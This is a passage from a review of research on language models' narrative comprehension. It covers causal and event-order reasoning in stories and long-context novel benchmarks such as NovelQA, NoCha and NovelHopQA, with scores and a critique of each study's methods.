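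Recent scores are much higher. In 2026, Tian and colleagues tested several search methods on FairytaleQA, with a DeepSeek-V4 model judging the answers. GPT-5.5 answered 89.3% of the questions correctly with the best method and 58.5% with the worst. The tales are short enough to fit into a current model's context window, so searching could only leave evidence out, and 89.3% may underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do. Because a model judged the answers, these percentages are not comparable with ROUGE-L scores. They also combine all question types, so accuracy on causal questions could be lower.

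### Effects told before their causes

Stories also mention effects before their causes. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) with about 2,500 artificial narratives. They had a language model invent events, linked them into a chain in which each event causes the next, and had the model write a narrative that states every link. As a check, some of the researchers read 100 narratives without seeing the chains and recovered the right order for 98%.

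They then asked GPT-4o whether one event in a narrative causes another, for ten pairs of events per narrative. Indirect causes count, so in a chain $V_1\rightarrow V_2\rightarrow\dots\rightarrow V_N$ the event $V_i$ causes $V_j$ whenever $i<j$. The narrative states only $N-1$ of these $N(N-1)/2$ causal relations. For a chain of 12 events, that is 11 of 66, and GPT-4o has to infer the other 55.

Some narratives describe a chain of events from first cause to last effect, and others describe it in reverse. In one reversed example, a successful wine tasting made a charity fundraiser possible, and the organisers held the tasting because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience. GPT-4o did very well on the forward narratives but much worse on the reversed ones, often mistaking the event mentioned first for the cause. The problem got worse as the chains got longer. Asking for step-by-step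 reasoning or supplying worked examples barely helped.

GPT-4o accepted the same kinds of link in forward narratives, so the order of telling must account for the difference. This holds even if the exhibition only enabled the fundraiser and didn't cause it, as a strict reader might object.

### Causes that contradict common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues also wrote narratives in which causes have unlikely effects. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, losing sleep makes her happier, and her happiness improves her thinking. Every link is explicit, and causes come before their effects. GPT-4o still did poorly when asked about pairs such as the stressful job and the happiness, apparently because it answered from general knowledge and not from the story.

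A more realistic test used chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from web pages. GPT-4o itself classified about 5% of the relations as unusual, such as erosion of a stream bank leading to higher prices. Each narrative had two versions, one with sentences written by a language model and one with sentences taken from the web. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those from a method in which GPT-4o first writes out the whole chain.

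| Narrative | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Chain written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, expected causes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, unexpected causes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, expected causes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, unexpected causes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

GPT-4o did little better than chance on unexpected causes in web sentences, but some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. One web-based narrative joins a sentence about tired workers having accidents in mines and factories to a sentence about accidents as the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. The two sentences describe largely different accidents, so a careful reader could doubt that the first claim leads to the second. The story of the woman with the stressful job is a better test because all the events happen to one person.

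In fiction, events often have causes that would be impossible in real life. In one FairytaleQA story, a princess eats some apples and grows a pair of horns. Everyday knowledge helps a model explain why Cam ordered a pizza, but it would mislead the model here.

### Writing out the causal graph first

A causal graph is a diagram of events with an arrow from each cause to its effect. When Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the graph of a whole narrative, it usually put the events in the right order, even when the narrative ran backwards or contradicted common knowledge. They then read the answers off the graph without querying GPT-4o again, which nearly eliminated the drop in performance on backward narratives.

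The benefit disappeared when GPT-4o answered using both its graph and the backward narrative. They suggest that building a graph forces the model to work through the whole story, but seeing the story again lets it fall back on the shortcut. The graph could instead have helped by sparing the model from reasoning across several links, but this is less convincing because GPT-4o did that reasoning well in the forward narratives.

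Graphs helped less when the causes did not form a simple chain. Heavy rain, for example, may cause both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o was only slightly worse on such narratives, but in the CauseNet tests, drawing the graph first did not help significantly. These narratives also state every causal link, so the method remains unproven on ordinary fiction with unstated motives.

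All three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, were released in 2024, before training models to reason at length became standard. Prompting an older model to reason step by step is a weak substitute for that training, so these results may not hold for current models. However, in the October 2026 test by Sakhawat and colleagues, small reasoning models still tended to follow the order in which events are told.

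### Vows, plans and parts of larger events

Nested events and sub-events are easy to confuse because both involve one event "inside" another. A nested event is the content of another event, as when Dain vows to help Almayer find a gold mine and the search is what he vows to do. A sub-event is part of a larger event. When a company buys a film studio and takes on its debts, taking on the debts is part of the purchase.

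If a passage reports a sub-event as part of something that took place, the sub-event happened too, but the content of a vow or a belief may never happen. The timing also differs, since taking on the debts happens during the purchase, while the search for the mine can only come after the vow. A model that treats the search as part of the vow will put it at the wrong time.

ESTER, by Han and colleagues, counts an event as a sub-event only if it is part of the larger event in meaning and its participants, time and place match or fall within those of the larger event. HiEve, an earlier dataset of news stories, requires only that one event fall within the other in time and space. The models tested in ESTER generally scored lower on sub-event questions than on causal ones. The sub-event questions in the test set have more answers to miss, with an average of 3.1 correct answers compared with 1.9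 for causal questions.

Researchers have paid less attention to how small events make up a scene or plotline. Sang and colleagues found few tests of this, though summarizing a chapter requires some understanding of it.

Their survey covers tests of causal, conditional, temporal, sub-event, coreference and counterfactual relations, and they note a lack of tests on what speakers in a story intend. None of the event-relation tests isolates nested relations, so the 154 nested questions from the 2021 sample are still useful, although they concern whole books and are not clearly separated from other types.

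Some tests include nested events without labelling them. The Albanian passage mentions the rebels' bid to oust the president. The overthrow is the content of the bid and has not happened, but ESTER's question about it is counterfactual. In another dataset, on literary events, programs must mark only events that a text presents as having happened. A program should mark Dain's vow but not the search for the mine. This tests whether it can separate the two, but not whether it can identify what he vowed.

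Many answers in TellMeWhy are also nested, because a motive is often an event that a character wants to happen. For example, Sandra goes to see the polar bears because she wants to take pictures of them. She takes the pictures in the last sentence of the story, so a model could copy the answer from there. A better test would use stories in which the character's plan fails, and include questions about both what the character wanted and what happened.

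### How much narrative is in the training text

If models are weak on causes and motives, it may be because their training text contains too few good examples. The June 2026 study by Johnson and colleagues is a first attempt to measure what that text contains. It examines Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of more than 3 trillion tokens from web pages, news, books, Reddit, Wikipedia and other sources.

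They sampled about 13 million three-sentence passages and scored them on 12 features of narrative, including how much a passage conveys a character's thoughts and feelings, how concrete it is, and how many neighbouring pairs of events are causally linked. Because that was too many to label by hand, people labelled 400 passages as a standard, a Gemma model labelled tens of thousands more, and two small models trained on Gemma's labels scored the rest. On event relations, the small models reached an F1 of 0.75 against the human labels, compared with 0.90 between two people.

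Features of characters' inner lives scored close to the minimum on average. Reddit and Project Gutenberg books scored high on conflict and on telling events from a character's point of view, while Wikipedia scored low on both but was better at placing events in time. Passages from a single source varied almost as much as passages across the whole collection, so adding more text from a "narrative" source would not reliably add more of any particular feature.

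Models may still have many stories to learn from, despite these averages. The sample deliberately overrepresents narrative, so it can't show what proportion of Dolma is narrative, and even a small proportion could be a great deal of text. One-thousandth of Dolma's 3 trillion tokens is 3 billion, or about 23,000 novels of 100,000 words. Three-sentence passages also can't show how often a cause and its effect are chapters apart, and those examples are the most relevant to reading novels.

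The study also did not test whether any of these features affect what a model can do. Johnson and colleagues suggest training models on different mixtures of text and comparing how well they handle narrative, or testing one model at several points during its training.

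## 2024: Whole novels inside the context window

The reader models of 2021 worked from a few passages because they couldn't take in more. By early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a context window of 128,000 tokens and Claude 2.1 had one of 200,000. By the middle of the year, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million. The average NarrativeQA story is about 60,000 tokens long and fits into any of these. Developers no longer needed retrieval to work with a story of that length, though they could still use it to save money.

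Running a model on so much text was still difficult. With 200,000 tokens, a basic transformer makes 40 billion token-to-token comparisons at a time. Wang and colleagues, who built NovelQA, estimated that calculating them all at once for a small open model would take about 2.5 terabytes of memory. Their four graphics processors together had about an eighth of that, so they had to use memory-saving software.

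### NovelQA's books and scores

NovelQA's 89 books are 65 out-of-copyright novels from Project Gutenberg and 24 copyrighted ones that the researchers bought. They average more than 200,000 tokens, over three times the NarrativeQA average. Annotators picked novels they had already read, which let them ask about details that plot summaries would leave out. They wrote 20 to 30 questions on each novel and supplied the passages or reasoning that supported each answer. Three of the researchers checked the results and kept 79.4% of the questions.

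Models either answered in their own words, with GPT-4 as the judge, or chose from four options.

| Model | Own words (%) | Four options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4 | 46.9 | 71.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 46.0 | 66.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| People | 90 | 97 |

The human scores come from 100 questions on five novels, answered by people who knew the books well. Giving models answer options raised their scores by more than blind guessing would. If GPT-4 had answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest from four options, it would have scored about 60%, but it scored 71.8%. It could probably rule out some wrong options or pick out a correct answer that it couldn't produce unaided.

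When GPT-4 answered in its own words, it got 63.9% of single-hop questions right but only 37.6% of detail questions. Questions about meaning, which make up about 40% of the detail questions, account for much of the low score. They can require a model to find a sentence from an interpretation of it, and GPT-4 got only 12.9% of them right. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each scored about 55% on the other detail questions, so the low detail score does not mean that models generally overlook small facts.

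Wang and colleagues took the low scores on "times" and "span" questions as a sign that models have trouble following sequences in time and extents in space. This is doubtful for the "times" questions, which mostly involve counting. One sample question on NovelQA's website is how many letters Robert has written to his sister, with 9, 10, 11 and 12 as the options. A model that overlooks one letter will get this wrong even if it interprets all the others correctly.

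### Evidence after the first 100,000 tokens

Models did much worse when the evidence for an answer came after the first 100,000 tokens of a novel. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 32.0%, and Claude 2.1's fell from 62.0% to 30.6%. Wang and colleagues concluded that models had difficulty using information beyond this point, perhaps because they had seen few texts of that length in training.

Some of the drop occurred because the researchers cut text from the end of any novel that was too long for a model's window. GPT-4 could take in less than two-thirds of a 200,000-token novel, so it did not receive the evidence for many of the later questions. Its score of 32.0% on the later questions is close to the 34.3% it scored on the whole test without any book, when it could answer only from its training or by guessing. Claude 2.1 received more of each novel, so truncation is a weaker explanation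 for its drop, although the average novel also exceeded its window.

The position of the evidence also mattered in novels that fit in the context window. In those of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 and both InternLM2 models did better when the evidence was near the beginning or end than in the middle. These novels weren't truncated, so the models must have had some difficulty with text they received.

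Later models seem to handle long inputs better. *LongBench Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on samples of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on samples of about 256,000, though most other models' scores still fell as length increased. Each length uses different samples, so this is weaker evidence than results from the same questions at different lengths.

### True and false claims about new novels

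Most of NovelQA's books are classics, which models may remember from training. To avoid this, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) uses mostly recent fiction. Its dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, including 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. The books average 127,000 tokens and range from 49,000 to 336,000.

Twenty-three people wrote pairs of claims about books they had already read, first a true claim and then a false one that differed only in what it said about the same event or character. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model wrote one of the claims. The model under test receives the whole book and one claim, explains its reasoning, and answers true or false. It receives the other claim in a separate request. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both claims correctly, so random guessing would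 score 25%.

An example on NoCha's website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. Nusis, an expert known as an "Apoth", examines a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest belonging to a character named Rona. In the true claim, she can't work out what type of portal it opens, while in the false claim she can. The annotator explains that the object is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning. To see why Nusis fails, a reader has to connect her examination with what the book reveals about the object. Passages that describe it as a key would be misleading on their own.

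The pair also shows why the test needs both claims. One model that Karpinska and colleagues tested labeled the true claim false, with the incorrect explanation that the key had not come from Rona's chest. It did not repeat this error when given the false claim, which it correctly labeled false. The model would have received full credit if the test had contained only the false claim.

### Scores, and contradictory answers

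Karpinska and colleagues tested six closed models and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also tested GPT-4o with excerpts chosen by BM25, the keyword search formula used in the 2021 system, instead of the full book. Of the open-weight models, the next table includes only the best one.

| Model | Pairs tested | Pair accuracy (%) | True claims right (%) | False claims right (%) |
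|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0 | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2 | 57.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 34.2 | 51.7 | 78.1 |
| Command R (open-weight) | 445 | 22.5 | 74.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, 50 excerpts | 1,001 | 49.7 | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | 1,001 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 81.7 |
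| GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | 1,001 | 28.2 | 33.7 | 90.0 |
| Random guessing | 1,001 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The number of pairs varies because each model received only the books that fit in its context window, and the Gemini models refused about half of the requests, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models answered, the models ranked in the same order, and GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

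GPT-4o labelled both claims correctly in 344 of its 617 pairs. It called both claims true in 134 pairs and both false in 124, and got both labels the wrong way round in only 15. It therefore gave two contradictory claims the same label in 42% of the pairs. Its errors came mostly from judging the two claims inconsistently, and rarely from a consistent but mistaken account of what happened. Models make a similar mistake on short texts when they give the same answer to a question about "before" and one about "after".

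This tendency also explains how a model can do worse than chance. A model that calls every claim true scores 50% on single claims but zero on pairs. With a simplified prompt that asked only for a verdict, Command R did much better on true claims than on false ones. Every open-weight model got below 25% of pairs right, which shows that these models had little grasp of the books and tended to repeat one answer.

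All six closed models did best on historical fiction (56.4% on average), worse on contemporary fiction (46.8%) and worst on speculative fiction (38.8%), which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that general knowledge is less useful when a book invents its own world. In earlier tests on short narratives, GPT-4o similarly often went wrong when a story's causes contradicted common knowledge. The speculative books were also the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average. But length can't be the whole explanation, because models did better on the historical books than on the shorter contemporary ones.

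### Comparing models with people

The human score usually quoted for NoCha is 97.4%, which is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 55.8%. To check the labels, new readers of six of the books judged 152 individual claims and agreed with the annotators on 148. That is a score for single claims. If a reader's errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, the score on pairs would be

$$0.974^2\approx 0.949$$

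or about 95%. If the 152 claims were 76 complete pairs, the four disagreements must have affected between two and four of them, so pair accuracy would be between 94.7% and 97.4%. The correction is small for people because they made so few mistakes.

The choice of measure makes a big difference for models. GPT-4o labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly, about 21 points below the human readers, but the gap on pairs is about 39 points. Both gaps are calculated from the same answers, but pair accuracy shows more clearly when a model can't tell the true version of an event from the false one.

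### What the models got wrong

Some mistakes were about how events are related. In Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher called Wyatt apologises to the narrator, Ernest. The true claim is that Wyatt apologises because he believes one of his authors, McTavish, left Ernest a bad review. The book never states this directly, but soon makes it fairly clear. GPT-4o rejected the claim, pointing out that the apology was vague and that someone else turned out to be behind the review.

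Wyatt acted on a belief that turned out to be false, but GPT-4o judged his motive by what the book reveals later. It had found much of the relevant evidence, so search was not the main problem. The question is both causal and nested, because the belief causes the apology and is about an event that never happened.

In another case, the model seems to have missed the evidence. Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder* moves between 1966, when Emily Sparrow is pregnant, and the present. The 1966 chapters leave open which of two men is the father. Near the end, one of them, John, tells Emily's granddaughter that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that the child was John's on the grounds that the text never named the father. A reader has to combine the two timelines to work out that he is.

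Models also gave correct labels with faulty explanations. In John Brownlow's *Assassin Eighteen*, two characters discover that they had the same dream while underwater. Claude 3 Opus correctly marked this as true, but its explanation placed the conversation after a different rescue much later in the book. Retrieval systems of the 2021 type often confused similar scenes in this way, and Claude 3 Opus did so even with the whole book in its context.

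Three of the researchers checked explanations for books they had read, looking only at claims that the models had labelled correctly. They found errors in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Some of these errors were minor, but they suggest that pair accuracy can still overstate how well a model understood a book. An explanation may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer, so a flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model misread the book.

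### One sentence, one passage or the whole book

Annotators labelled 121 pairs from eight books by how much of the book each pair depended on. They judged that 12.4% required only one or two sentences, 39.7% a longer continuous passage, and 47.9% global reasoning over the whole book. The six closed models averaged 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs, 47.6% on the passage-level pairs, and 41.6% on the global pairs.

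The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The one-or-two-sentence group has only 15 pairs and the global group has 58, although several models answered each pair. The 18-point gap is probably between about 1.3 and almost 3 times its standard error. The low figure assumes that all the models found the same pairs difficult, and the high figure counts every answer as independent evidence.

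Pairs labeled as needing global reasoning also require a model both to find more evidence and to relate it, so a lower score on them doesn't show which step failed. Even when one or two sentences were enough, the models failed on about 40% of pairs, so combining distant events was not their only problem.

The length of the input also added to the difficulty. Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy on one group of short-story claims fell by 44.5 points when the model received a whole collection instead of just the relevant story, although the Gemini models were much less affected. Even with that story alone, no model did very well.

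### GPT-4o with excerpts

With 50 excerpts found by keyword search, GPT-4o scored 49.7%, more than any other model scored with the full text. The excerpts averaged 285 words and together made up about 17% of a book. On the 353 pairs shared by both conditions, GPT-4o scored 51.0% with the excerpts, about seven points less than with the whole book. Keyword search therefore found much of the information needed to answer correctly.

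Five excerpts come to about 1,400 words, close to the most that any of the 2021 reader models received. Given only these excerpts, GPT-4o scored 28.2%, barely above chance. GPT-4o was much more capable than the 2021 models, so this is good evidence that a few passages chosen by keywords are not enough for questions of this kind, however capable the model.

The scores on true and false claims help explain why. With five excerpts, GPT-4o accepted only 33.7% of true claims but rejected 90.0% of false ones. It seems to have treated missing evidence as evidence that a claim was false. More excerpts raised its score on true claims to 65.7%, and the full book raised it to 77.5%. On false claims, it did slightly worse with the full book than with excerpts. The full-book score covers fewer books, so the comparison is inexact, but nearly all the benefit of more text came from accepting more true claims.

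Excerpts worked best when the evidence was short. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the one-or-two-sentence pairs right, compared with 45.8% of the passage pairs and 41.4% of the global pairs. Karpinska and colleagues attribute the low global score partly to the system ordering the excerpts by relevance instead of by their place in the book. A reader who gets events out of order has to reconstruct the sequence before judging what caused what.

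GPT-4o also did better with the full text than with retrieved passages on *SagaScale* (2026), a later test on complete novels.

### Needles in haystacks

When long context windows first appeared, the usual test was the "needle in a haystack". In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the tester inserts an unrelated sentence into a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. By varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence, the tester can see whether retrieval is unreliable in any part of the window.

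Models that did almost perfectly on this test did poorly on NoCha. In texts of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo found a simple needle every time and averaged 89.6% over eight kinds of needle test, but its pair accuracy on NoCha was 40.2%. Command R found the simple needle in 98% of cases and averaged 84.8% over the eight, but did worse than chance on NoCha. Another team measured the needle scores, using an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo.

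The percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A model with 77% accuracy on single claims would get about 60% on pairs if its errors were independent. Even so, a model that could find and understand everything in a novel would score close to 100% on both tests.

One reason for the difference is that a needle stands out from the text around it, like a sentence about sandwiches in an essay about business. A model can pass a needle test by noticing what is out of place. The evidence in a novel is part of the story and doesn't stand out in this way. The bayonet scene in *Jacob's Ladder*, for example, is one of several violent scenes with the same main character.

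The question in a needle test also tends to share words with the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) used a version without these shared words. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the text might mention only that someone lives beside a landmark there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 94.7% of such questions correctly in texts of 250 tokens and 45.6% in texts of 32,000. The model could usually make the inference in a short text, so the difficulty came from having to make it while searching a long one. Questions about novels often pose the same problem because they describe scenes in the words of a summary, which can be quite different from the words of the novel.

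Finally, a model can answer a needle-in-a-haystack question from a single sentence. It doesn't have to connect that sentence to a second event or reinterpret it after a later revelation. Only about an eighth of the labelled NoCha pairs depend on so little text.

RULER is a larger, harder set of artificial tests that adds other tasks to the needle tests. Five of the models tested on NoCha scored between 43.3% and 94.4% on it. They rank in the same order on NoCha with the standard prompt, from Gemini 1.5 Pro at the top to the small open model Phi-3-mini at the bottom. RULER was therefore a reasonable guide to which of these models was better, but not to whether any of them could understand a novel.

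Developers also chose different tests, which made their results hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), an independent comparison of ten models, lists what each developer had published. Amazon had reported a needle test for Nova Pro but nothing for Nova Premier, and Google had used a different test for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Later scores on NoCha and NovelQA

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that by February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had taken the lead on NoCha from GPT-4o with a score of 67.4%. This was nearly 12 points higher, but still far below the roughly 95% expected of people. The NoCha team keeps most of the data private so that developers can't train on it, which also means that outsiders can't test new models on the full set. Much stronger models have come out since, so 67.4% is a poor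 guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

Small open-weight models improved too. Pham and colleagues had language models condense 479 older novels into outlines and summaries, then write true and false claims from these. Training on the claims and the full texts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha and Qwen2.5 7B from 24.1% to 32.4%. Both final scores are only a little above chance.

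The trained Llama model scored 76.0% on new claims produced by the same method. Pham and colleagues think the gap arises because people ask about small details that an outline leaves out. NarrativeQA's summary-based questions have a similar limitation.

They also examined false claims that their Qwen model had wrongly accepted. The false detail was an event in 43.2% of these claims and a person in 31.6%. Only 6.3% involved time, as when a claim placed a meeting before a failed murder attempt instead of after it. That share may be low because few claims overall tested the order of events, so it doesn't show that the model was good at ordering them.

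The public part of NoCha covers only out-of-copyright classics, so scores on it are not comparable with those above. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave both the search model and the reader a summary of the whole book. Their 14-billion-parameter reader reached a pair accuracy of 55.6% with three retrieved passages, 49.2% with five and 54.0% with ten. These percentages imply only 63 pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by four pairs. They had also trained the reader on claims from *CLIPPER*, which probably helped because the task is almost identical.

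Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.3% on NovelQA when answering in its own words, still slightly ahead of the best result in *Storyline Trees*, 60.3%. The open model Qwen3-235B reached that score by searching the book with a plot outline. It scored 51.8% from the full text, cut where necessary to fit its context window. The two studies used different judges, so the two-point difference means little. Neither tested the strongest models of 2026.

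Pal and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given four options per question, correctly answered 90.1% of single-hop questions, 84.1% of detail questions and 56.7% of multi-hop questions. They also had to shorten many of the novels, but they removed the questions whose evidence had been cut, which left 1,035. Missing text therefore can't explain the low multi-hop score. Counting questions, like the one about Robert's letters, may largely explain it, because a model can get them wrong even if it finds nearly all of the evidence.

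## The same questions at different lengths, 2024 to 2026

Length may explain why a model does well on short stories and badly on novels, but the two tests also use different questions and texts. NarrativeQA uses the same questions for summaries and full stories, but a summary differs from its story in more than length, because it states things that the story only implies. Several studies since 2024 have kept the questions the same and varied how much text comes with them.

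### Stories cut to several lengths

Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says each story comes in several versions, from the original down to almost the shortest text that keeps the key details. To answer, a model has to work out what characters know, follow the order of events, and infer what the story leaves unstated.

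In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 became the first to score 100% on versions of about 128,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, and the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini were well behind. The test probably had only 32 questions at that length, because 29 right out of 32 gives 90.6% and no score out of 36 does. The two leading models would then be three questions apart. A model with a true accuracy of 91% would also get all 32 right about one time in twenty, so o3's perfect score doesn't show that its true accuracy was 100%.

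A later comparison went up to 192,000 tokens. The Decoder reports that o3's accuracy collapsed at that length, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. o3's context window was 200,000 tokens. If its reasoning also had to fit in the window, a 192,000-token story left only 8,000 tokens for the question, the reasoning and the answer. The collapse may therefore have been due more to a lack of room to reason than to trouble understanding a longer story.

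Whoever shortens a story also has to decide which details matter, and the scenes they cut include many that a model could have confused with the one that answers the question. A drop in accuracy on the longer versions could come from those scenes or from the length itself.

### One to four paragraphs in a stretch of a novel

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the length of the text and the number of pieces of evidence separately. It contains 4,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote about 83 out-of-copyright novels. The researchers started with a paragraph containing a name, place or object that occurs at least 50 times in the book, and GPT-4o wrote a question about that paragraph. They then added a second paragraph containing the same name, place or object, and GPT-4o rewrote the question so that it needed both. Repeating this gave questions with up to four steps. In their example,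 a woman finds a map marked with an X, sees the same mark on a statue, takes a key from the statue and opens a stone pedestal with it. The four-step question is how she opened the pedestal.

Seven models answered the questions using only the source paragraphs, which averaged 192 tokens for one-step questions and 917 for four-step questions. They also answered using continuous stretches of the novel that contained those paragraphs, and using seven passages found by searching the whole book. The table gives average accuracy in percent, as judged by GPT-4.1.

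| Steps | Source paragraphs alone | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Seven retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 43.8 |

Going from one step to four lowered the models' scores by one point when the paragraphs were side by side and by 12.6 points when they were within 64,000 tokens of a novel. The models could evidently combine the four paragraphs, so most of the difficulty came from having to do it inside a long text.

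Gupta and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is still a central challenge, but failures to find the evidence could produce the same pattern. At 64,000 tokens, the models kept about 92% of their short-text accuracy on one-step questions. If they had a 92% chance of finding each paragraph, and needed all four, their four-step accuracy would be

$$93.2\times\left(\frac{86.4}{94.2}\right)^4\approx 66$$

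The actual figure, 73.8%, is higher. The calculation is rough, because finding one paragraph may make the next easier to find, and some questions may be answerable without all four. But nothing in the scores suggests that the models had extra trouble relating the paragraphs once they had found them.

Doubling the text from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 6.0 points, with no clear trend by the number of steps in a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two best models, fell from 82.5% to 78.6% on four-step questions. Without any text, no model correctly answered more than 7% of a sample of one-step questions or more than 2% of four-step ones, so memory of these famous books explains very little of the models' accuracy.

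Gupta and colleagues report discarding every question that any model missed when given only the source paragraphs. But they removed only 37 of the 1,000 one-step questions, although the weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, missed about 91. Some of its errors on the long texts must therefore be on questions it couldn't answer from the source paragraphs either. Each step links paragraphs that share a keyword, and many of the answers are lists, such as four omens of a flood, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle causes or motives.

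### Plot, places and elapsed time in forty novels

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from early 2025 on whole novels. The models had to summarise the plot with one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story. The test used 40 novels, ten in each of four length groups.

Writing an answer key for 40 novels would have been expensive, so the researchers compared each model's answers from the full text with its own answers from single chapters. The model first did the tasks one chapter at a time, and the researchers combined these answers into one for the whole book. They then scored how closely the full-text answer matched the combined one, from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for the four models that could take in the longest novels.

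| Model | Plot, under 32,000 tokens | Plot, over 128,000 | Places, under 32,000 | Places, over 128,000 | Time, under 32,000 | Time, over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

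On plot summaries, three of these four models did as well on the longest novels as on the shortest, so Hamilton and colleagues go too far in concluding that none of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. The clearest drops were in other models. Gemma 3 27b fell from 0.66 on novels of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens to 0.16 on the next group, below the 0.25 expected from comparing summaries of unrelated novels. This suggests that the model failed to produce a usable summary at all.

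The answers about places were poor even for short novels, so they could not get much worse for longer ones. These answers count as similar only if they list the same characters, and a model working chapter by chapter may include minor characters that it omits when given the whole book.

Elapsed time is the task closest to event order, but the comparison is weak here. Hamilton and colleagues added up a model's estimates for the separate chapters. This total counts a week twice if two chapters cover it from different characters' points of view, and it may leave out ten years that pass between chapters. Models also did equally well when given only the title and author, so the scores are almost no evidence that they followed the story's chronology.

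The best evidence on length comes from a variation in which Hamilton and colleagues kept the novel and the task the same. They asked about only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the chapters, and either left the rest of the book in the prompt or removed it. Removing it improved the answers, most of all when the novel was long and the relevant part was short. The models didn't need the extra chapters, but including them made it harder to tell where the relevant part ended. A model that summarised ten chapters when asked for eight would lose points even if it had understood all ten.

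### True or false at 250 and 3,000 tokens

None of these tests on fiction can separate a failure to find the evidence from a failure to use it. An earlier experiment with much shorter texts came closer. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) started with 300 true-or-false problems that each depend on two facts. In one problem, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Placing three events in order requires the same kind of inference.

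Levy and colleagues put each of the two facts at the start of a short paragraph that added no new information, then surrounded the two paragraphs with irrelevant text to make versions of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Average accuracy across GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and two Mistral models fell from 92% on the shortest version to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would score 50%.

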